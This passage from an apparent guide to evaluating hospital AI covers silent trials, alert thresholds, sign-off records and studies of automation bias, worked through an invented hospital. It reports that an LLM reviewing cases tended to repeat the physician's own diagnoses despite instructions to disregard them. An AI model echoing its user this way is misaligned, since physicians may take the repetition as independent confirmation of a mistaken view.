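The entry rule can also change unnoticed. If nurses start measuring pulse and breathing more often once the flags are visible, more patients will cross 15%, and some of them will be less ill, which makes the flagged group appear to do better. The hospital should report the number of flagged patients per 1,000 admissions for both periods. If it changes the threshold, it can reselect the baseline group from the stored scores, but if it changes the model version, it must recalculate every score from the stored inputs. Baselines also go out of date as patients, data and practice change (drift), so the silent run should end shortly before the advice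 begins.

### What clinicians had already noticed

Earlier estimates for the invented hospital assumed that staff were already worried about half of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. A silent run can replace this assumption with a count. For each correct flag, the hospital looks for the first recorded sign that someone suspected a problem and compares its time with that of the hidden flag.

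In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare several signs that clinicians suspect a problem. A note that mentions a suspected infection is closest to the moment of recognition, but doctors often write notes late or not at all. Orders for blood cultures or a scan have clearer times, although some are routine and made without any suspicion. Treatment usually comes later still, and diagnostic codes may follow days afterward. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the sign in advance and repeating the analysis with a plausible alternative. They also warn that clinicians may suspect a problem without recording anything.

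In three months, the invented hospital's model correctly flags 120 patients. Suppose staff had already called a doctor or ordered tests for 60 of them before the flag, and did so within an hour after it for another 25. For the other 35, or 140 a year, the flag came more than an hour before anyone acted. If an hour or less of warning makes no difference to the outcome, then with the earlier shares the advice might prevent 10 or 11 declines a year instead of 18.

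Some models depend on clinicians' suspicions without anyone intending it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, the model uses the order as an input, and the risk score goes up. The prediction is correct, but it only repeats what the doctor already suspected. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity did almost as well as published models using the full record.

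The early version of Epic's sepsis model seems to have had this problem. Wong and colleagues' 2021 external validation at Michigan Medicine covered 38,455 hospitalizations and found the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. Yang and colleagues report that another evaluation of an early version found an AUROC of 0.62 when it included every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When it excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

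Epic has updated the model since the 2021 result. For an updated version, Yang and colleagues cite an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, which fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, or when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, whichever came first. These figures are much better, and critics should not use the old ones against the new version. But they measure how well the model ranks patients, not how many hours of warning a particular ward would gain at its own threshold. A hospital still has to measure that itself.

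The silent run can also make a model look worse than it is. If a doctor notices the 71-year-old woman's infection without seeing the flag and treats it in time, the woman doesn't decline, and the hospital counts the hidden flag as false. Tonekaboni and colleagues raise this problem for intensive care, where clinicians detect and prevent many emergencies. Reviewers can read a sample of the records behind the flags counted as false to estimate how often treatment prevented the decline.

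### Comparing the model with a score calculated by hand

Many hospitals already use an early warning score that nurses can calculate by hand from pulse, breathing, blood pressure and a few other observations. A new model has to improve on that score to be worth its cost, and not every model does. Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven hospitals. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which can be calculated by hand, ranked patients by risk slightly better than Epic's prediction model, the Epic Deterioration Index. A machine-learning score called eCART, which some of the same researchers had developed, did better than both.

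A small group of patients may also get most of the benefit. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark. A machine-learning model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients who already had a NEWS of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000. The study used old records, so it can't show that identifying these patients would have saved any of them.

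During the silent run, the hospital can calculate NEWS for every patient at almost no cost and choose a NEWS cutoff that would also produce 2,400 flags a year. If NEWS finds 450 of the 800 declines and the model finds 480, the hospital would be buying the model for 30 more correct flags. At the earlier shares, those 30 flags would prevent about one decline a year.

### Choosing the threshold

Because the hospital stores every score, it can work out what would have happened at thresholds other than 15%. Scaled up to a year, the invented hospital's results might look like this:

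| Threshold | Flags | Flags per day | Declines flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 3 | 280 | 35% | 23% |
| 15% | 2,400 | 7 | 480 | 60% | 20% |
| 3% | 5,000 | 14 | 600 | 75% | 12% |

Lowering the threshold from 15% to 3% raises sensitivity from 60% to 75%. The model finds 600 declines instead of 480, but it raises 5,000 flags instead of 2,400, or about 22 extra flags for each additional decline found. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% adds only six flags for each additional decline. The number grows as the threshold falls because the patients not yet flagged are at lower and lower risk. At a threshold of 3%, the model would have flagged the woman on the surgical ward at her earlier risk of 6%, before her pulse changed.

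As calculated earlier, this rise in sensitivity would prevent only four or five more declines a year. The 2,480 additional false flags would lead doctors to treat 620 more patients needlessly, and about six of those would suffer harm, so the lower threshold is worse for patients. At ten minutes per flag, staff would also spend 433 more hours a year responding to flags.

The same assumptions give a rough lower limit for the threshold. If a patient's true risk is *r*, a flag prevents a decline with probability *r* × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.0375*r*. It causes a needless harm with probability (1 − *r*) × 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025(1 − *r*). The two are equal when *r* is about 6%, so flagging patients below that risk does more harm than good. Flags also take staff time, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. At 15%, the hospital gets about seven flags a day, which the ward doctors think they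 can examine within 30 minutes.

This calculation again gives equal weight to a prevented decline and a needless harm. It also assumes that doctors judge each flag as carefully when they receive twice as many, and they probably won't. The model must also be calibrated, because if it overstates risk twofold, a displayed risk of 15% is really 7.5%, close to the limit.

Kwong and colleagues instead chose their threshold to reach 90% sensitivity, a target their clinical experts agreed on because missing an obstructed kidney would be particularly harmful. In the final model, sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup, including each sex and each type of ultrasound machine, but specificity varied far more. A fixed sensitivity target is easy to explain to clinicians, but it doesn't limit the number of false flags, so the hospital should set a limit for those as well. It should also choose the threshold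 using the first part of the silent run and test it on the rest, since a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it.

### Little agreement on method

Nobody has yet published a formal standard for silent runs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) searched three databases for evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and included 75 of the 891 articles it identified. The included articles used different names for silent runs. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found in the patients at the time, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also contained relatively little about how people would use the software or about involving patients and staff.

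The review in *Nature Health* describes only published work, so it may miss some of what hospitals learned. It may also miss models that failed. In *Project CANAIRI*, a web page from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), Melissa McCradden describes the silent trial as the "algorithm graveyard" at the Toronto children's hospital where she used to work. If other hospitals drop failed models without publishing the results, the literature makes models look more dependable than they are.

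McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international group trying to write the missing guidance. According to AIML's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the group planned to review existing practice, survey experts and produce resources for hospitals and patients. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that a silent trial can test much more than accuracy, including data security, thresholds, fairness to local patients and whether the software fits into the working day. The guidance was still in development in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory. Cases such as the infants' kidneys support her, but a rule requiring only an AUROC would leave out most of the checks that matter on a ward.

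### What stays unknown, and the correct warning nobody sees

A silent run cannot show how staff would respond to the advice, because they never see it. The hospital may know that a flag would have appeared at 2:00 and that nobody ordered a test until 3:30, but not whether the doctor would have come at 2:10, finished with another patient first, or dismissed the flag after three false alarms that night.

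Tonekaboni and colleagues designed a partial test of whether a model's score influences someone's judgment. Medical trainees go to a child's bed, record their own estimate of the risk, then look at the model's estimate and say whether they have changed their minds. The trainees work in the unit but do not treat its patients during the study. Because they have no responsibility for the child and have time to fill in a form, their responses are a poor guide to how the doctor on duty would respond.

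Hiding the model's predictions from staff also raises an ethical problem. During three silent months, the invented hospital's model correctly flags 120 patients who go on to decline, and nobody treating them sees the flags. The main defense, as before, is that nobody yet knows whether showing the flags would help patients. The model also produces 480 false flags in those months, and it could turn out to be as useless as the first version of the kidney model. Patients also get the same care they would have had without the software.

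That defense is weaker for someone who watches the scores as they come in. An analyst who sees that a patient's risk is 85% and tells nobody may be withholding help from that patient. The hospital can mostly avoid this by storing the scores unseen and analyzing them in batches after the patients have gone home. The protocol should still name a clinician to call if someone sees an alarming score by accident. The project team can record the call and analyze the results with and without that patient.

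Batches don't solve the problem for diseases that develop slowly, because a possible lung cancer on an X-ray still matters a month later. A sepsis flag is useless after a week. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service in which reviewers examined the output afterward, using anonymized data. Anonymization protects privacy but can prevent reviewers from contacting a patient whose cancer doctors missed. A hospital that tests such a model should let one authorized person trace records back to patients and should decide in advance which findings require contacting them.

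The reasons for keeping the predictions hidden also weaken as the results come in. Once the model has passed its checks and the hospital has chosen a threshold, a project team that wants a larger baseline can usually get it from old records instead of withholding warnings for another few months.

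## Presenting the advice and designing the sign-off

Once the silent run has given the hospital a tested model version, a threshold and a baseline, the hospital has to decide how a flag will reach the ward and what a clinician must do with it. Stanford Hospital in California, which has described its choices in detail, uses the Epic Deterioration Index. The index calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from 31 measurements in the patient's record, and Stanford flags patients whose score reaches 65.

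### Who receives the flag

At Stanford, the patient's nurse and doctors receive the alert at the same time. According to the workflow sheet, the nurse and a colleague first examine the patient to check whether the alert makes sense. The nurse and doctors then hold a short meeting, called a huddle, in person or by phone. The nurse describes any concerns, the doctors suggest a likely cause, and together they go through a checklist of responses, such as new orders, a family meeting or a transfer to intensive care. The nurse records who took part and what they decided, and the doctors record the likely cause.

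The alert prompts staff to meet but doesn't require a specific treatment, so it is still advice only. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) linked the intervention as a whole to fewer emergencies among patients with scores near 65.

*Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains why Stanford alerts nurses as well as doctors. In interviews, the Stanford team learned that nurses and other staff who disagreed with a doctor often didn't feel able to act. An alert that the nurse and doctor can both see gives the nurse a reason to call the doctor. In *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Ron Li, who led the project, says the alert starts "a conversation that otherwise may not have happened."

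Doctors often complained that they learned nothing new from the model. Li and colleagues reply that doctors who already knew a patient was at risk often still didn't do what the risk called for. If so, the earlier estimate of 18 prevented declines at the invented hospital is too low, because it includes no benefit from flagging patients staff were already worried about. But the reply is based on the project team's impression, and they didn't count how often this happened.

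When an alert goes to two people, each may leave the response to the other. At Stanford, nurses contributed to every completed huddle record, while doctors documented very little. In a survey of 19 residents (doctors in training), half said they responded to alerts by contacting the nurse or going to the bedside, so some doctors probably took part without recording it. A hospital that wants a sign-off should alert both people but name one who must sign. At the invented hospital, that is the ward doctor, who can order the tests.

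### Whether and when to interrupt

An alert can interrupt, for example with a pop-up or a phone message, or wait on the screen until someone looks. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Vanderbilt University Medical Center neurology clinics that didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days and flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. The software randomly assigned each flagged visit to a pop-up or to a line in the patient summary that the clinician could open.

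| | Pop-up | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar risk. There is no sign that the quieter alert led to more assessments, but the comparison between years isn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the alert discouraged them. No suicide attempts occurred in either group, and the trial was far too small to show whether the pop-up prevented them.

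Interrupting also has a drawback, since more than half of the pop-ups didn't lead to a decision to assess the patient. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford limits interruptions. It uses an icon on the patient list, a banner in the patient's record and a phone alert when the patient first crosses the threshold. The phone alert goes out at most once in 24 hours. The invented hospital could do the same with its seven flags a day, but it should be more reluctant to interrupt doctors 14 times a day, as the 3% threshold would require.

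The alert also has to arrive when its recipient can act on it. Stanford checked whether the model could predict an emergency six to 18 hours ahead, because clinicians thought a shorter warning would leave too little time to respond. The supplier's own test had also counted predictions made shortly before the event. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one alert that asked doctors to verify a patient's medications before the pharmacist had finished with the list, and another that warned nurses about suicidal thoughts but offered no action to take.

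### What the notice shows

Stanford doesn't show staff the score. The model's AUROC there was only about 0.70, and Holdsworth and colleagues worried that staff would take a score of 80 to mean a higher risk than 70, a distinction the model couldn't reliably make. Staff instead see an alert that the patient has a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or a rapid response team in the next six to 18 hours. That figure is the alert's positive predictive value, put in plain words. A hospital that found good calibration in its silent run has less reason to hide the predicted risk.

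Staff can also see how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. This helps them spot a flag based on an old or mistyped value, but it doesn't tell them why the patient is ill.

Nurses quickly lose trust in vague alerts. *Scientific American*'s "AI enters the exam room" (2026) describes the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its notifications reported changes in vital signs without specifics and often led nowhere. UC Davis Health said it tested the sensor alongside its existing monitors and didn't adopt it, because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

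A useful notice for the woman on the surgical ward might read: "Pulse 118, was 88 at midnight. Breathing rate 26, was 16. One in five patients with this flag deteriorates. No blood results since yesterday morning. Please examine." This gives the doctor specific readings to check and shows what information is missing.

Staff also need to know how many patients the model misses. At Stanford's threshold, it flagged only 20% of the patients who deteriorated. Clinicians in a focus group still wanted the alert, as long as it didn't replace their usual checks. A hospital could print a reminder above the patient list that patients without a flag may still be at risk.

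### When nobody answers

The protocol has to cover times when the ward doctor can't be reached, such as during surgery at night. Stanford's software prompts another huddle if the patient is still flagged after 24 hours, but by then the prediction's window of six to 18 hours has passed. Stanford's workflow sheet doesn't name anyone else to call in the meantime.

The invented hospital expects a sign-off within 30 minutes. It could repeat the notice after 15 minutes and send it to the senior doctor on call after 30. If one flag in ten still goes unanswered, that is 240 a year, and about 48 of those patients will deteriorate. The log should record these flags as "no response," since "override" would imply that someone had made a decision. The software should never treat silence as agreement. If it paged the rapid response team automatically, its use would no longer be advice-only.

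### Whose opinion comes first

With a language model, the hospital can choose whether the doctor reads the advice before or after forming an opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

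Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works, pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, and could then revise their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticize both.

| Condition | Average score |
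|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 43 physicians scored 75% on their own answers before they saw the AI's and 82% after revising them, so the gain measures how much the same people improved. Overall scores differed by three points between the two orders (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8). The trial couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than ten points, so it doesn't settle which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect care, physicians who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

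This is weak evidence for putting the AI first, because the AI was usually right in these cases. A physician who simply copied its answers would have scored well, but copying would do damage whenever the AI was wrong. The physicians also didn't have to question or examine a patient, because the written case supplied the findings.

Advice shown after the physician's own assessment also made some answers worse. In the 146 cases where the physician went first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 and fell in 12 (8%). Most of the drops were one point out of four. Everett and colleagues didn't estimate how many of these changes would have hurt a real patient.

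They also found that the AI tended to repeat what the physician had written, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of cases when the AI came second, and in 3% when it came first. A physician who has missed the correct diagnosis may then get the same mistaken list back and take it for confirmation.

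A better design, which the trial didn't test, is to keep the physician's answers from the model at first. The software sends the model only the facts of the case and hides the model's analysis until the physician has recorded an assessment. It then shows the physician the analysis and sends the model both opinions, so the model can comment on the differences. This prevents either opinion from influencing the other before both are on record. The design may take somewhat longer, since physicians who followed the instructions and answered first spent about a minute and a half more per case than those who saw the AI first.

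A ward flag is harder to hide, because it is the reason the doctor comes. The notice can still show the changes in pulse and breathing but withhold the predicted risk until the doctor has examined the woman and entered "looks ill," "does not look ill" or "unsure." The doctor already knows from the flag that the woman's predicted risk is above 15%, so this assessment is only partly independent. If she needs treatment at once, the doctor should treat her and fill in the record later. A hospital short of time could ask for the early assessment on one flag in ten, which would still produce 240 assessments a year.

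### What the sign-off records

A complete record for the woman might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before the risk appears | Looks ill | How often the advice changes a decision |
| Advice and model version | 23%, threshold 15%, version 3.2 | Which version and threshold produced the flag |
| Final decision | Accepted: blood tests and antibiotics | Whether doctors accept correct flags more often than false ones |
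| Reason | New fever, tender abdomen | Where the model and the doctors disagree, and why |
| Times | Flag 2:04, opened 2:09, examined 2:19, signed 2:27 | Where delays arise |
| Name and role | Ward doctor on night duty | Who carries the work and the responsibility |

The software can fill in everything except the two judgments and the reason, so the doctor needs less than a minute.

Many systems have only a button marked "acknowledge." A doctor might press it after examining the patient and either agreeing or disagreeing with the flag, because treatment has already started, or to clear the screen during another emergency. The log looks the same in every case, so a hospital could report that staff acknowledged 100% of flags without knowing whether anyone had examined the patients. More specific options can also mislead. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians who saw the pop-up chose to assess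 suicide risk 121 times, but their notes contained an assessment in only 63 of those visits.

Adding a box for reasons doesn't help if staff don't enter meaningful ones. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The alerts came from fixed rules rather than AI, but the sign-off problem is the same. The recorded reason was "physician approved override" in 43% of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" in another 38%. Staff typed an explanation for fewer than one in 200 overrides, and two thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC."

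Many of these doctors probably had good reasons for overriding the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed a sample of 307 alerts judged 79% of the overrides appropriate, but for newly recorded drug allergies they judged only 16 of 37 appropriate. The recorded reasons did not help distinguish safe overrides from dangerous ones.

Specific override reasons work better. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which covers an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, the most common reason was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement." A hospital can and should check later whether anyone did, because clinicians can make such promises just to get past the alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors explained 44% of overridden drug-interaction alerts with "will monitor as recommended," while reviewers judged about a third of all the overrides inappropriate.

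When Stanford's residents were asked what kept them from following the workflow, 30% said they had just assessed the patient, 14% mentioned their workload and 14% disagreed with the model. A hospital could use these answers to design a menu of responses to ward flags, with the options "already assessed and treating," "examined, findings do not fit," "data wrong or out of date" and "cannot attend, passed to," followed by a name. A doctor who chooses "already assessed and treating" agrees with the model, so the hospital should count that answer separately from disagreement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against judging alerts by a single override rate, since an override may be a justified clinical decision.

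### How advice becomes an order

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs because her kidneys weren't working properly. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

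This is Hart's account of events a few years ago. A hospital spokesperson said they couldn't comment on a specific case, but that the hospital regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgment. Both statements can be true, because the software may only have displayed a warning, while the protocol attached to it made that warning an instruction. Hart says the nurse had no accepted way to refuse. The doctor stepped in only because the argument was loud enough to hear.

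To prevent this, a hospital should let a flag start an examination but require a doctor's order for treatment. It should also give nurses written authority to hold a treatment prompted by a flag and call a doctor, and name someone senior they can call if they still disagree. Anyone judging a hospital's program should read the sepsis protocol as well as the software manual, because the protocol may require staff to start fluids after a flag even if the manual describes the flag as advice.

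Targets can have the same effect. If the invented hospital set a target of giving 90% of flagged patients antibiotics within an hour, staff would treat 2,160 patients a year to meet it, and at least 1,680 of them were never going to deteriorate. At the earlier rate of one harm per hundred needless treatments, about 17 patients would suffer harm, compared with five when doctors are free to judge. Stanford set its target for completed huddles, which staff could meet without agreeing with the model. It deliberately set the target at 50% rather than 100% because four out of five flagged patients don't deteriorate and some don't need the full procedure.

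Paperwork can also push doctors toward agreement. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that if rejecting the advice takes more explanation than accepting it, or if managers monitor overrides, doctors can feel safer following the software than using their own judgment. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the remedy takes little effort. The form can ask for one reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and managers can review some acceptances as well as overrides.

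### The added work

At the invented hospital, a five-minute huddle between a nurse and a doctor takes ten minutes of staff time per flag. That adds 400 hours a year to the 400 already estimated for responding to flags, and spending one minute on each record adds 40 more. If the advice prevents 18 declines a year, the total of 840 hours comes to about 47 hours of work per prevented decline. That may well be worth it, but the hospital has to find those hours in the staffing plan before the launch.

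Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, described this problem to Scientific American. He estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that the tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems carefully. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more accurate than Stanford's, so greater accuracy alone may not make the workload acceptable.

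Nurses at Stanford were more positive. Of the 30 who answered a survey on the first ward, almost all said the workflow added value, and some had begun to check flagged patients more often. Another 22 didn't answer and may have liked it less. Recorded huddle completion also rose after Stanford upgraded its documentation tool, which made recording easier.

Modi recommends removing low-value work before adding a new tool. The invented hospital could stop asking nurses to fill in a separate escalation form if the sign-off records the same information. It could also let a doctor who is already treating a patient silence the phone alert for six hours, unless the predicted risk rises sharply, while the software still stores every score. The hospital should base staffing on the number of flags per ward and shift during the silent run, because seven a day across the hospital can still be too many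 for the only doctor on one ward at night.

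## Testing whether clinicians catch the model's errors

The sign-off log records what clinicians decided, but not whether they were right. The earlier estimates for the invented hospital assumed that doctors act on three quarters of the useful flags and dismiss three quarters of the false ones. Sign-off protects patients only if doctors accept right advice more often than wrong advice. If they accept both equally often, they are no better than chance at telling useful flags from false ones. After a few months of live use, the hospital can check how often doctors accept each kind.

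### Measuring selective acceptance

The hospital draws a random sample of 200 flags and asks a panel of experienced clinicians whether each patient needed new tests or treatment, given only the information available at the time. The panel doesn't know what the ward doctor decided. Suppose it finds that 80 flags warranted action and 120 did not. The hospital then matches each judgment with the doctor's decision in the log.

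| | Doctor acted | Doctor did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action warranted | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Action not warranted | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Doctors acted on 60 of the 80 warranted flags (75%) and 72 of the 120 unwarranted ones (60%). The overall acceptance rate of 66% doesn't show how little they distinguished between the two. They made the right decision in 108 cases, and accepting 66% of flags at random would have produced about 94 right decisions. At another hospital with the same acceptance rate, doctors might act on 76 of the warranted flags (95%) and 56 of the unwarranted ones (47%). Sign-off there would be much more useful, because doctors would make the right decision in 140 cases.

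If doctors also act on 60% of the false flags in the earlier calculation, needless treatment harms about 12 patients a year instead of five. The advice still prevents 18 declines, so the net benefit falls from 13 patients to six or seven. Automatically treating every flagged patient gave a net benefit of five patients, so sign-off would add very little.

The panel finds 40% of flags warranted, while the model's positive predictive value is 20%. The two figures differ because a flag can be warranted even if the patient never declines, as when she has an early infection, gets antibiotics and recovers.

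With 200 flags, the 15-point difference between the two acceptance rates has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points. This is precise enough to detect a serious problem but far too imprecise to compare individual doctors. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every flag, the review takes 67 hours of their combined time. Halving the margin of error would take 800 flags and 267 hours.

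The hospital has to sample flags at random or correct for how it chose them. A safety team might prefer to review 100 acceptances and 100 overrides, because overrides are rarer and seem more interesting. With the same doctors, the measured acceptance rates would then be about 61% for warranted flags and 44% for unwarranted ones, unless the team weighted each group by its actual share of all flags.

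### Keeping the panel independent

Reviewers who know that a patient died may find warning signs that nobody could have recognized beforehand. The hospital should therefore hide the outcome and everything recorded after the decision from them. It should also hide the predicted risk, as in the silent run. If the reviewers also assess 50 patients the model didn't flag, they can't assume that it flagged everyone in the sample.

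The record before the flag doesn't include what the doctor saw at the bedside. The woman on the surgical ward, for example, may have looked well at 2:19. The panel can first decide from the earlier record whether the patient needed an examination. It can then read the doctor's findings, without the conclusion or the orders, and decide whether the patient needed tests or treatment. This method is imperfect because doctors may describe their findings in a way that supports what they had already decided.

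Reviewers also need practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the physicians who reviewed the 1,469 Kenyan encounters mentioned earlier first attended a half-day workshop and scored 30 practice records, which four other physicians had scored to set a standard. Even so, one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 recommendations classed as major safety concerns. Two people should judge each flag separately, with a third to settle disagreements, because random mistakes by the panel mix warranted and unwarranted flags together and make doctors look worse at telling them apart than they are.

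### Patients whom the model and the staff both missed

A sample of flags leaves out the patients the model missed. In the invented hospital, 320 patients a year deteriorate without a flag, and staff have to notice them unaided. They may do this less well once they expect software to warn them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening, but the result is still a good reason to check for missed patients.

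The panel can test whether clinicians catch the model's misses by reviewing the records of unflagged patients who deteriorated, about 80 in three months. It reads each record only up to the point one hour before the deterioration and decides whether staff should have acted on signs that were already there. Suppose 50 patients had such signs and staff responded to 27 of them (54%), compared with 35 of 50 (70%) during the silent run. A 16-point drop would be worrying, but with 50 patients in each period the margin of error is 19 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With 200 patients in each period, or about a year's worth, the margin is nine points.

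A review that starts from patients who got worse misses anyone whom everybody overlooked but who recovered anyway. The hospital can find some of these patients by looking for people the model didn't flag despite a high NEWS, the hand-calculated warning score.

For a language model that comments on treatment plans, the equivalent is a plan with a serious mistake that the model didn't flag. The panel should review some consultations in which the model raised no concern, because a doctor may take the lack of a comment as approval.

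### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure automation bias more precisely in experiments, because they know which advice is wrong. Sánchez reports a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

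| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They might have been more careful if a real patient's treatment had depended on their answers.

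Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

Training didn't prevent the problem in a later experiment with a language model. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. The physicians who graded the answers didn't know which group each participant was in.

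| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the reasoning score was 14.0 points lower in the group whose advice contained errors (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

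The trial had no group without AI advice, so it couldn't measure how well these physicians would have done alone. The 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. A physician who ignored every recommendation might also have scored below the group with unaltered advice.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the fall is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports them. It gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under either label. Whether the trial found automation bias in the strict sense depends on whether the written cases contained evidence against the wrong advice that the physicians overlooked. Without such evidence, even a careful physician could have been misled.

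If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, warning doctors not to trust computers won't be enough. Doctors will also need the facts that let them check the advice, such as the two pulse readings and the time of the last blood test. A model's error can also affect more patients than one consultant's wrong belief, because the model can repeat it on every ward.

The experiments included errors more often than most language models would make them, and doctors who rarely see errors may be less prepared for them. With ward flags, frequent false alarms may instead make doctors more likely to dismiss correct advice than the participants were. A hospital can't tell from either kind of study how often its own doctors will accept advice.

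### Right and wrong advice in the Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan clinics provide some of the few measurements from ordinary care. In the earlier review, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians fully followed 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations and partly followed another 42, or 58% in total. Beneficial advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 encounters, which they calculate as 22% of the cases where the model gave such advice. (Their detailed results count 67 of these risks as fully removed and 51 as partly removed, but the paper's summary describes all 118 as fully removed.) In 362 other encounters, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

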